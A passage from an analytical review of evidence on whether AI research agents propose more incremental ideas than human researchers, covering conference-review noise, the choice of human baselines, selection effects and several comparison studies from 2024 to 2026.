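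Reviewers also agreed less about impact than about quality. When two committees judged the same papers in 2014, the correlation between their scores was 0.55 for quality and 0.27 for impact. A researcher who makes a paper more unusual is therefore relying on reviewers' judgement of impact, which is the less consistent of the two.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with about five times as many papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committee members did not know that each paper had a second copy.

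| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, mainly because they agreed on which papers to reject. Some of the disagreement is also less serious because it concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a paper that could reasonably have been either accepted or rejected.

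The committees agreed much less about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Scores also predicted later influence poorly. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the quality score and citations seven years later. The impact score correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16.

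Neither experiment tested how researchers respond to this noise, so its effect on risk-taking has to be inferred. In 2021, a paper accepted by one committee had roughly even odds of being accepted by another. Suppose a researcher can reliably produce sound, modest papers of this kind. If three conferences judged one independently at those odds, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 88%. Making the paper outstanding would add little, because the committees rarely agreed on the best work. An ambitious project that fails produces nothing to submit, so it can't benefit from lucky reviews. Noise therefore reduces the reward for excellence without reducing the penalty for having no paper.

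Inconsistent reviewing can also protect unusual work. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if committees make mistakes, the mistakes should vary, because otherwise the same type of paper would be rejected every time. They traced 680 of the papers rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared in other venues. The most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A bold paper can still succeed after a mistaken rejection if its authors are able to wait.

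### The position of graduate students

Graduate students usually have the most to lose from rejection. Cortes and Lawrence warn that people increasingly judge researchers by how many papers they have at leading conferences, and that this measure is least reliable early in a career, when researchers have few papers over which luck can average out. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of submissions in 2021. At that rate, a student who submitted four papers would have a 31% chance of having none accepted, if the decisions were independent. Students can lower that risk by writing more papers, which is easier when projects are smaller.

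The conference calendar probably encourages small projects too. In 2021 NeurIPS took submissions until 28 May and announced its decisions on 28 September. After the 2014 NeurIPS decisions, authors had six days until the deadline of AAAI, another large AI conference, and about a month until that of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. Of the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 72 appeared at AAAI and 57 at AISTATS. A student with a nearly finished paper can revise and resubmit it within days, while one whose method has just failed may need months to produce something to submit.

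Limited computing power probably has a similar effect. A student with a few processors can change one component of an existing model and measure the difference, but cannot train a large model from scratch to test a new design. The student may choose the smaller question because of the laboratory's budget, even while knowing that the larger one matters more.

Direct evidence about how young scientists respond to such pressures again comes mostly from biomedicine. UChicago Medicine describes a young researcher who must publish often and so favours incremental experiments, which journals are more likely to accept. James Evans, who worked on the biomedical network studies, said in an interview that we cannot simply ask researchers to take more risks while their careers depend on publications, citations and tenure. He wants funders to change the rewards instead, for example by funding people rather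 than projects, so that a scientist could combine a few risky projects with safer work.

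## Which people to compare agents with, and under what constraints

Anyone comparing agents with people has to decide which kind of human work to use, and check how much time, help and selection went into the work on each side. A doctoral student in machine learning might have an idea written down in an afternoon, a workshop paper, a preprint that no conference has accepted and, after three years, one conference paper. Each would give a different impression of how incremental the student's research is.

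### Five human baselines

| Human baseline | Tends to understate | Tends to overstate |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students asked for an idea | what they would propose with months to think and their own careers at stake | the typical student, if the study recruits only those who have published |
| Workshop authors | the size of their projects, since a short paper may hold only the first results | the average quality of what people try, since organisers reject some of it |
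| Typical preprints | the ambition of leading researchers, since many preprints are exercises or abandoned projects | how often projects succeed, since many failures never become preprints |
| Accepted papers | the risks people take, since bold projects that failed are missing | the average quality of people's ideas, since authors and then reviewers have picked the better ones |
| Oral papers | how much ordinary, modest work people do | the originality and importance of a typical researcher's year |

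The right comparison group depends on what the agent has produced. An agent's untested proposal is most like a student's untested idea, and a finished agent paper that nobody has selected is most like a preprint. Oral papers are a suitable comparison only for asking whether agents can match the best human work. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) tests this by giving a model the papers that preceded each of 77 orals from NeurIPS 2025 and counting a success if any of ten generated ideas matches the oral. A model that misses all ten times may still have had a good idea, so the test measures resemblance to celebrated work and provides little evidence about how incremental the other ideas were.

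### What has to be the same on both sides

A fair comparison would match agents and human researchers on topic, literature, time, computing budget, number of attempts, selection of outputs and knowledge of later events. No study has matched all seven, and matching some of them has drawbacks.

Giving people and agents the same topics makes the ratings of their ideas comparable, but it hides some of the choices that could make agents more incremental. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) gave people and a model the same list of topics because they worried that a model choosing freely might drift towards safer topics that reviewers would find less exciting, and they did not want to measure that. Any such drift is part of the answer to whether agents choose incremental directions.

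It is hard to give agents the same literature that human researchers had, because researchers find much of it themselves. Chen and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier papers, identified by working backwards from a finished human paper. The models therefore didn't have to search for relevant work, but they lacked everything else the human researchers had read or tried.

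Time and number of attempts are easy to confuse. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points to RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks on which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Its human score for 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. A person who worked on one task for 32 hours could have learned from early mistakes and might have scored differently. The number of attempts also affects models' results. On MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past machine learning competitions, OpenAI's older model o1-preview reached medal level in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts at each competition, it reached that level at least once in 34.1% of competitions.

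Equal computing budgets don't guarantee equal effort either. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested stopped after using less than half of their model budget.

A model whose training data include a human paper can repeat the paper's idea from memory and so look bolder than it is. One safeguard is to collect the model's ideas before the human papers are public. Si and colleagues did this for a planned comparison with a 2024 conference, storing their agent's ideas in July, three months before the conference was due to release its accepted papers. Another safeguard is to limit what the agent can read. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let agents search only papers from before 2026 and compared their proposals with papers from 2026. However, four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on those papers.

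### The best of ten

Selection can create a large difference between two groups that have equally good ideas. Suppose reviewers score ideas for quality, and that people's ideas and agents' ideas both follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person has ten ideas, recognises the best one and publishes only that. The study counts every agent idea. The expected score of the best of n ideas is

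$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, \dots, X_n)] = \mu + \sigma m_n, \qquad m_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, φ(z) the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) the share of the curve below z. For ten ideas, m is 1.54. The published human ideas therefore average about 6.5 and the agents' ideas 5, although nobody had better ideas than anyone else. In a direct contest between one published human idea and one agent idea, the human idea would win ten times out of eleven. All eleven ideas come from the same curve, so the agent's idea has only one chance in eleven of being the highest.

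The advantage grows slowly with the number of ideas. It is 0.56 standard deviations for the better of two, 2.51 for the best of a hundred and 2.75 for the best of two hundred.

Real researchers cannot identify their best idea with certainty. If their judgement has a correlation of r with the idea's actual quality, and both follow bell curves, the advantage shrinks to rσm. At a correlation of 0.3, the best-of-ten advantage is 0.46 points instead of 1.54.

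The same formula shows that selection can also make people look more incremental. A researcher who has ten ideas may publish the one most likely to work. If such ideas tend to be less novel, r is negative when the score measures novelty. At r = −0.3, the published ideas would average 4.54 for novelty, compared with 5 for all the ideas people had in mind. So one has to know both whether a human baseline is selective and what people selected for.

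### The 2024 experiment

Si and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison of people and a model so far, and its design is still the most careful of its kind. The scores are out of date because the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

The study recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to write research ideas. Most were doctoral students. All worked in the United States and had published at least one paper at a major AI conference or similar venue. They had 12 papers on average. Each chose one of seven topics and was paid $300 to produce one idea within ten days. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on the task. The five ideas that reviewers scored highest earned a further $1,000 each.

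All seven topics concerned prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. The topics included reducing social bias, writing code and handling many languages. Si and colleagues chose prompting partly because they planned to test the ideas next, and prompting ideas are cheap to test.

For each topic, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. It dropped near-duplicates and ranked the resulting proposals in a five-round tournament, with the model judging them in pairs. The top proposals formed one set of 49, and the lead author chose another 49 by hand from the agent's output.

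The people and the agent received the same instructions, worked example and template, which had sections for the problem, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every idea in a uniform style, and the lead author checked that this had not changed the content of the human ideas. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the AI ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

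Next, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. Each idea received two to four reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score per idea | Human ideas | AI ideas, chosen by the agent | AI ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
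| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas for novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, but the difference could be due to chance.

Reviewers described the human ideas as better grounded in earlier work and more practical, but sometimes less innovative, which reverses the usual complaint that agents are incremental. One human idea resembled a known technique in which a model solves problems by writing programs, and added only a step in which the model first decides whether to use code. A reviewer wrote that another human idea would not be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work". AI ideas were more often vague or too expensive. One required further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter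 model.

### How good the human ideas were

In a survey afterwards, the writers placed their submitted idea, on average, in the top 43% of the research ideas they had worked on. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea for the study and 12 already had it. Si and colleagues conclude that the human ideas were probably of about median quality for these researchers.

The agent's proposals, by contrast, came from a large pool. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a comparison of two ways of generating and selecting ideas, and want future studies to report how many ideas each side generated and how it chose among them.

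In the selection example, the gap in novelty between human ideas and those the agent chose was 0.76 points, or about 0.57 standard deviations of the ideas' scores. A perfect judge choosing the more novel of two ideas would produce a gap of about that size, so the difference might have disappeared if each writer had submitted two ideas and such a judge had kept one.

But the agent was poor at judging ideas. Si and colleagues tested whether its ranking method could tell the reviewers' top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter, and it was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing from a large pool of ideas helps little if the ranking is almost random, so the agent's selection may explain only a small part of its lead. Human reviewers did little better. When the researchers split them into two halves, one half's scores predicted the other half's top and bottom ideas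 with 56.1% accuracy. Expert judgements of AI research are still about this noisy. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that two experts comparing the same pair of automatically produced reports agreed 58% of the time.

### Four thousand ideas, two hundred different ones

Most ideas in the large pool were also repeats. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its text embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea on the topic. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were not duplicates. As the agent generated more ideas, the share that were new fell and the total number of new ideas levelled off, even though its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

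The agent's ideas therefore covered a narrow range, even though reviewers rated them individually as more novel. The reviewers could not have noticed this because each of them saw at most seven ideas. However, there is no human figure to compare with the 5%, because nobody asked a researcher or group of researchers for 4,000 ideas on one topic. People would surely repeat themselves too.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, compared the titles of 100 human papers on each of 12 topics with the titles of up to 100 proposals per topic from a slightly cheaper version of the same agent. The proposals' titles were more tightly clustered, with a spread that was on average 0.76 times that of the human titles. However, titles show only the broad direction of a project, and the human papers presumably came from many teams, while one model wrote all the proposals. The result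 is consistent with the idea that a field of researchers pursues a wider range of projects than one model, but it doesn't show that a single researcher does.

### A hundred hours later

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 by people and 24 by the agent. Each researcher named preferred topics and then received a random idea on one of those topics, without learning whether a person or the agent had written it. Random assignment mattered because researchers who chose for themselves would have taken the ideas that looked best.

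The experts had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method, and made about three changes per project in both groups. The work took 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind, and each project received four or five reviews.

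| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas also ended up below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects the final difference was not significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

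Reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether the ideas would work, and they often assumed they would. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, weak experiments and high running costs that the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked. In six AI projects, the researchers saved time and money by using automatic scoring instead of the human evaluators the proposal had called for, such as native speakers of several languages. Removing those six projects did not change the conclusions.

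The drop could have other causes. Of the 66 people who began, 23 did not finish, though only one stopped because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out. Those who worked on human ideas spent 113 hours on average, compared with 94 for AI ideas. The extra time might have produced better papers, but reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

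Ratings of proposals also predicted ratings of papers poorly, which is a problem for every study that rates only proposals. The correlation between an idea's novelty scores before and after it was carried out was −0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ones.

On the follow-up's review form, a novelty score of 5 means that an idea differs from earlier work in ways that are "very incremental rather than substantial", and 6 is the lowest score for an idea that is probably original enough for a new paper. Both groups' final scores averaged just below 5. On average, experts therefore considered both the human and the AI projects incremental, and their scores do not show that either group's projects were more incremental.

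### Whether higher novelty ratings mean bolder choices

In the 2024 ratings, experts compared ideas on the same topics, in the same format, and found the language model's less familiar than people's. This is evidence against the simple claim that a model asked for an idea proposes only obvious variations. The conclusion that agents make less incremental choices than people is much harder to defend from these ratings.

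An idea can seem new to a reviewer who doesn't know the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. The experts reviewed 50 documents, including 36 new proposals and the four examples that Si and colleagues had published. They judged 12 of the 50 (24%) to be copies or substantial borrowings, and the source papers' authors confirmed each case. Including cases where those authors couldn't be reached raises the share to 36%.

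Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating how certain a language model is of its answers, but the method matched an existing paper's step by step, with new names for the parts. The reviewers in 2024 had given it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for either group.

Telling experts to presume copying may have made them too ready to find it, although the confirmations guard against that. A more serious problem is that Gupta and Pruthi did not test human ideas in the same way. People also reinvent and borrow, so we can't conclude from the 24% that the agent's ideas were really less novel than the writers'. The finding does show that an ordinary review, which took about half an hour in the 2024 experiment, can miss an almost exact copy.

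The experiment also left little room for bold choices of question. Both sides worked on prompting, on topics from a fixed list, with ideas meant to be feasible within three months, so writers had no way to question the whole approach. The novelty scores therefore mostly compare methods for problems that someone else had picked.

The slightly lower feasibility scores also don't mean that the agent knowingly took risks. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that, in the same experts' ratings, ideas with higher novelty scores tended to have lower feasibility scores, but the tendency is weak, with a correlation of only −0.07 according to Si and colleagues. A proposal may also be hard to carry out because its author misjudged the resources it would need. For example, the agent suggested training a model with 176 billion parameters even though it had instructions to consider feasibility.

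Finally, an idea's novelty is a poor guide to whether it is worth pursuing. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.06 between novelty ratings and measured performance in MLRC-Bench, where agents try to improve methods in seven machine learning research competitions. The ratings could still be accurate, since a new method can fail, but an agent could score well for novelty without finding anything useful.

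### Evidence from newer models

In the 2024 design, researchers and agents proposed ideas on the same topics, and experts reviewed both blind. No one seems to have repeated it with models from 2026. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons by active researchers, but it uses them to rank models and agent systems against one another. Such a ranking can show which system researchers prefer, but not whether any system is bolder than a person.

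Repeating the experiment with language models as reviewers would be cheaper, but they seem to favour other models' work. Bao and colleagues asked two models to rate scientists' own hypotheses and AI hypotheses about the same puzzles. One gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 for novelty and the scientists' 6.20, and the other gave 6.67 and 4.36. No expert ratings in the study supported that preference. An automated replication could therefore reproduce the 2024 result even if experts would no longer agree with it.

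The expert review by Zhong and colleagues comes closest to a replication. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals by six models and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. On scales from 0 to 100, the papers averaged higher than the proposals for contribution (54 to 45), expected success (71 to 50) and feasibility (75 to 64).

Reviewers thought the agents' proposals less likely to work than people's, so these scores do not suggest that agents were choosing safer projects. But the comparison is much less even than the one in 2024. The human authors had presumably dropped many ideas that failed, and had chosen their own topics and schedules. The review did not score novelty separately. It was also less blind in practice, because reviewers correctly guessed that 86% of the agents' proposals came from an AI and wrongly guessed the same of 39% of the human papers.

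The models also differed widely. The 16 proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in July 2026, averaged 64 for contribution, ten points above the human papers, but scored lower than them on feasibility and expected success. The 2024 proposals showed a similar pattern. Nobody has yet carried out the DeepSeek proposals.

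## Agents' proposals compared with papers drawn from the same literature

Expert reviewers are expensive and often disagree, so four studies from 2026 used published papers as their human baseline. In each, the researchers gave language models or agents earlier papers that people had also worked from, had them propose new research ideas, and compared those ideas with papers that people had written. This let the researchers compare thousands of ideas, but it meant comparing untested proposals with finished papers.

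### Staying close to the starting papers

The largest of the four is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. The researchers sorted papers from Semantic Scholar into 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to mathematics, and drew 11,520 sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Four agent systems (the AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory and Co-Scientist) and a language model given only a single prompt proposed ideas from these sets. In Co-Scientist, several agents propose competing hypotheses and rank them in a tournament. The agent systems could look up further papers, but only ones that existed when the starting papers came out. With five different language models, they produced 219,655 usable ideas.

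The researchers compared the agents' ideas with human papers from the following year that cited at least one of the five starting papers. The agents' ideas had an average exploration distance of 0.322 from the starting papers, compared with 0.410 for the human papers. These distances correspond to angles of about 47 and 54 degrees from the average starting paper. The human papers were farther away in all 12 fields, by 0.069 in computer science.

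This supports the usual complaint that agents are incremental, but the comparison is uneven. An agent started from all five papers, while a human paper had to cite only one of them, perhaps for a dataset or in passing, and may have been about something quite different. Even a human paper that stayed close to the one it cited would be some distance from the average of all five. For example, if the five papers' arrows were each 60 degrees from the others, an exact copy of one paper would have a distance of 0.23. Human papers would therefore probably have scored higher even if people were no more adventurous than agents. A fairer test would count only later papers that build on most of the five.

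Exploration breadth avoids this problem because it compares ideas with one another. The researchers compared the agents' ideas in each area with an equal number of human starting papers. Average breadth was 0.554 for the agents' ideas and 0.599 for the papers, a gap of 7.5%. The agents' ideas were narrower in every field except mathematics. The gap is modest, and it isn't entirely separate evidence. An idea that blends five papers from an area tends to lie nearer the middle of that area than the papers themselves do, so a set of such blends will also be narrow.

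Different systems could produce similar ideas. Given the same five graph-learning papers and the same language model, ResearchAgent proposed PolyWalk-LR, and the other systems proposed PolyWalker, PolyDiff-GNN, AdaptiveWalk-GNN and GraphMamba. All five proposals carried information between distant points of a graph using random walks or polynomial functions, techniques that came from the starting papers. Across the whole study, the average distance was 0.572 between ideas from different systems and 0.570 between ideas from different language models. A laboratory that ran several agents would therefore gain some variety, but less than the human papers had.

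Among the agent systems, greater distance from the starting papers did not go with greater breadth. Agent Laboratory moved farthest from the starting papers, at 0.382, which closed most of the gap with people, but it had the lowest breadth of all the systems, 0.541. ResearchAgent stayed closer to its starting papers, at 0.313, and had the highest breadth, 0.570. Agent Laboratory's prompts tell the model at every step to make its new output very different from the last. Such instructions may move an agent's ideas away from the literature without making them different from one another.

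Small models alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Four of the five language models had between 8 and 35 billion parameters, but the fifth, OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4, produced the ideas closest to the starting papers, at a distance of 0.289, and the least varied, at 0.518. The small models' ideas may even seem more adventurous than they are, since an idea that drifts off topic gets a high distance. However, GPT-5.4 is only one model, newer ones have since replaced it, and it made only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all from papers published in 2022.

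### Machine learning on its own

The current version of the study does not separate machine learning from the rest of computer science. An earlier version covered only machine learning, using papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It used four systems and six open models across 19 research areas and produced 37,802 usable ideas. Agents' ideas lay on average 0.091 from the centre of their research area, about a quarter closer than human papers, which averaged 0.121. In the current version, which covers all fields, the gap on the same kind of measure is only 6%. The two versions defined research areas differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that machine learning is an exception.

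Larger models did not produce a wider spread of ideas in the earlier version either. Ideas from the two largest models, with 31 and 35 billion parameters, were closest to the centre, while those from the smallest, with 0.8 billion, were farthest from it.

The study also measured how often agents' ideas introduced new research questions or methods. In the current version, 10.5% of ideas had a research question that did not appear in the five starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. In the machine learning version, 14.9% of ideas had a new question, ranging from 11.6% for ResearchAgent to 21.0% for the AI Scientist. At first sight, this is strong evidence that agents stick to familiar questions.

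However, the researchers give no comparable figures for human papers. Many human papers also bring a new method to an old question, as the one on residual connections did. If the share of human follow-up papers with a new question were also 10%, agents would be no more incremental than people in this respect. The researchers already had the human papers, and labeling them in the same way would have shown whether this is the case.

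The figures for methods also depend on what counts as new. In the earlier version, a method counted as old if its text embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.87 with that of a method in the starting papers. By that rule, "adaptive label smoothing" was new even when the starting papers contained "label smoothing" (a standard way to keep a model from becoming overconfident), though a researcher might well call the change incremental.

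### Popular topics and citations

The study also compared the ideas with the topics other scientists went on to pursue. For each field, the researchers listed the most common tenth of the keywords in the next year's papers. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of those keywords, and the human follow-up papers covered 36.5%. The agents were therefore worse at anticipating popular topics, but popularity is an odd test of originality, because someone who deliberately avoided crowded topics would also score badly.

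The other measure is the average citation score of the 20 human papers most similar to each agent's idea. These neighbours had fewer citations than the human follow-up papers, and the gap was larger in computer science than in any other field. But the human follow-up papers were judged by their own citations, without the averaging over 20 neighbours that smooths out exceptional papers. The supplement defines the measure using neighbours for both the ideas and the human papers, which would be fairer. Even then, a paper's citations correlate only weakly with its neighbours', so the measure is poor evidence that the agents' ideas were less important.

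### Joining papers or changing one part

Chen and colleagues took 5,994 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and 5,689 from *Nature Communications*, which covers all the sciences, and identified each paper's closest predecessors. Nine language models each proposed one idea from every set of predecessors. The models worked from a single prompt without tools, so the results apply to agents only to the extent that agents share the tendencies of their underlying models.

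In the labels for motivation and contribution, the biggest differences concerned ideas that connect separate lines of work.

| Share of ideas | People | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate work, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Motivation is to connect separate work, machine learning only | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Method is mainly synthesis, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
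| Method is mainly synthesis, machine learning only | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |

In machine learning, even the model closest to human researchers gave this motivation about four times as often as they did. Human machine learning papers were spread almost evenly over the seven kinds of motivation, with a normalized entropy of 0.95. The models' proposals were spread less evenly, with entropies from 0.38 to 0.70.

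Chen and colleagues also condensed each human idea and each idea from two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, into one sentence and compared the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.4% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main verb in 0.9% of the models' ideas and 9.1% of the human ones.

The wording of the prompt explains little of this gap. The prompt described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and asked for a motivation that would "synthesize the research gap", which could have encouraged models to propose connecting the papers. When Chen and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones, the share of ideas with a connecting motivation fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

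The task itself may explain more. Both prompts gave the model a handful of papers and told it to find gaps and base its idea only on those papers, so connecting them is a natural answer. When the two models first read the papers in full and summarised them, connecting motivations rose from 456 to 551 in 1,000 ideas for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The way Chen and colleagues extracted the human ideas could also widen the gap. They asked a language model to identify each paper's innovation, departure from earlier work, and key insight. A summary that stresses departure may leave out how much a paper borrowed or combined. The models' proposals did not go through this extraction step.

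Still, the summaries alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the gap doesn't simply mean that the models' ideas were vague. When the labeling model scored how precisely each idea identified the obstacle it would overcome, on a scale from 0 to 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and people averaged 2.56, even though more than half of Claude's machine learning ideas had a connecting motivation. The labels also don't measure how large a step an idea takes, and a precise proposal that connects two lines of work may be a larger step than one that replaces a single component.

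### Whose starting papers

One of the smaller results from Chen and colleagues casts doubt on the finding that agents stay closer to the literature than people do. They measured how evenly each idea resembled the earlier papers on its list. The human ideas, which came from published papers, scored 0.72, slightly more even than those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.67) and Qwen3-8B (0.65). The models' ideas leaned more towards one or two of the earlier papers.

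A second score takes the evenness score, adds the idea's similarity to the average of the earlier papers, and subtracts the gap in similarity between the closest paper and the next closest. Without the evenness score, the remainder is 0.74 for people, 0.75 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.69 for Qwen3-8B. The remainder measures distance only roughly because it still includes that gap, but it provides no evidence that human papers are farther from their sources than models' ideas are.

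The likely reason is the choice of starting papers. Chen and colleagues selected earlier papers that fitted the human paper as closely as possible, which makes the human paper look closer to the literature. The larger study selected five papers for the agent and accepted any human paper that cited one of them, which makes the agent's proposal look closer. Agents may stay closer to the literature than people do, but a study would need starting papers that fit both equally well to show it.

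### What a field went on to publish

Zhong and colleagues compared agents with whole research communities in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents could search the literature up to the end of 2025 and had 20 steps to write a proposal. Six language models worked under four sets of instructions and wrote 300 proposals in each setting. The human baseline was 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. Many were preprints without peer review, and some authors had help from language models, so the baseline is closer to ordinary research than to the best research.

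To compare ideas, the researchers used a language model to divide each paper or proposal into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For every human paper, they searched for the five most similar proposals, and another model judged whether any of them matched the paper on each part. Matches on rarer parts counted for more. The researchers then ran the same test on human papers alone to see how often those match one another.

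People matched one another on only 11% to 14% of this weighted total, depending on the area. Agents averaged 18% of that human level. They did better on the literature they cited, at 26%. A group of 300 proposals has fewer chances to match than a group of several thousand papers, so Zhong and colleagues enlarged some groups, by up to 17 times, to make them as large as the human one. Matching improved slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

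The human papers had another advantage because someone publishing in August 2026 could respond to models and papers that had appeared since January, while the agents' literature stopped the previous December. Two human papers might match because both responded to the same event. Zhong and colleagues found that later training did not help, since the two models from before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four newer ones. But a model may have been trained on the 2026 papers without using them when it wrote from an older collection.

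A low matching score also does not mean that agents were incremental, because a proposal can fail to match by being too timid, too strange or a good idea that nobody pursued. In the study's own ratings, matching had little to do with ambition. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but experts gave its proposals only 18 out of 100 for contribution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals outscored the human papers on contribution but matched very few human ideas.

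In machine learning systems research, proposals by Llama 4 Scout matched the problem of up to 12.1% of human papers but the approach of at most 1.3%. People also agreed with each other more often on problems (28.3%) than on approaches (4.0%), because an approach is more specific. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's shortfall from the human rate was clearly larger for research plans than for problems, and in code generation none of its proposals matched a human plan.

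One example concerns models that send each piece of text to a few specialised parts, called experts. Fetching experts that are not already in fast memory slows the model down. A 2026 paper retrained the component that chooses experts so that it would favour recently used ones. One agent proposed nearly the same thing. Another proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding a system to predict which experts it would need and fetch them early. Neither approach is obviously more incremental than the other.

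### When agents choose freely within an area

Zhong and colleagues also varied how much direction the agents received, which helps separate the choice of a question from the choice of a method. In the setting with the least direction, an agent was told only that it was a researcher in the area. In another, it received a topic. In a third, it saw a list of the area's most common tasks and methods and how crowded each was. In the fourth, it received a topic and could also read proposals from an earlier round.

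The clearest comparison comes from automated research, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as there were human papers, 1,136.

| Source | Different tasks | Different methods | Different pairs of task and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents choosing freely | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents with a list of common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents with a topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
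| Agents with a topic and earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

When the agents chose their own tasks, they kept returning to the same few. They could cover almost as many tasks as people did once they had assigned topics and could see earlier proposals. This is some of the best evidence that agents choose questions from a narrower range than a human community does, although it comes from one model in one area.

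In all four areas, every group of agent proposals also had more repetition than the human papers. Zhong and colleagues scored a set's diversity by the share of each idea's parts that did not appear in similar ideas in the set. Human papers scored between 84% and 88%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 23% and 43% when choosing freely, and between 71% and 83% when given topics and earlier proposals. The agents' sets were smaller, which should have raised their scores, because an idea in a larger set is more likely to have a near duplicate.

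Like Gupta and Pruthi's comparison of titles, this compares one model with a whole field, not with a single researcher. It is still relevant to anyone who might replace a field's researchers with copies of one agent.

The expert review in the same study compared 48 proposals that matched a human paper with 48 that did not, to test whether the unmatched ones were good ideas that people had overlooked. Reviewers gave the unmatched proposals lower scores for expected success (47 versus 54) and feasibility (61 versus 66). Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions, not missed opportunities. But both groups scored about 45 for contribution, and their overall ratings differed by only about one point. With so few proposals, some of the other differences could be due to chance. If the scores are right, the proposals that departed most from human work were as worthwhile as the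 rest but riskier, because they were less likely to succeed.

### Rebuilding the ideas behind oral papers

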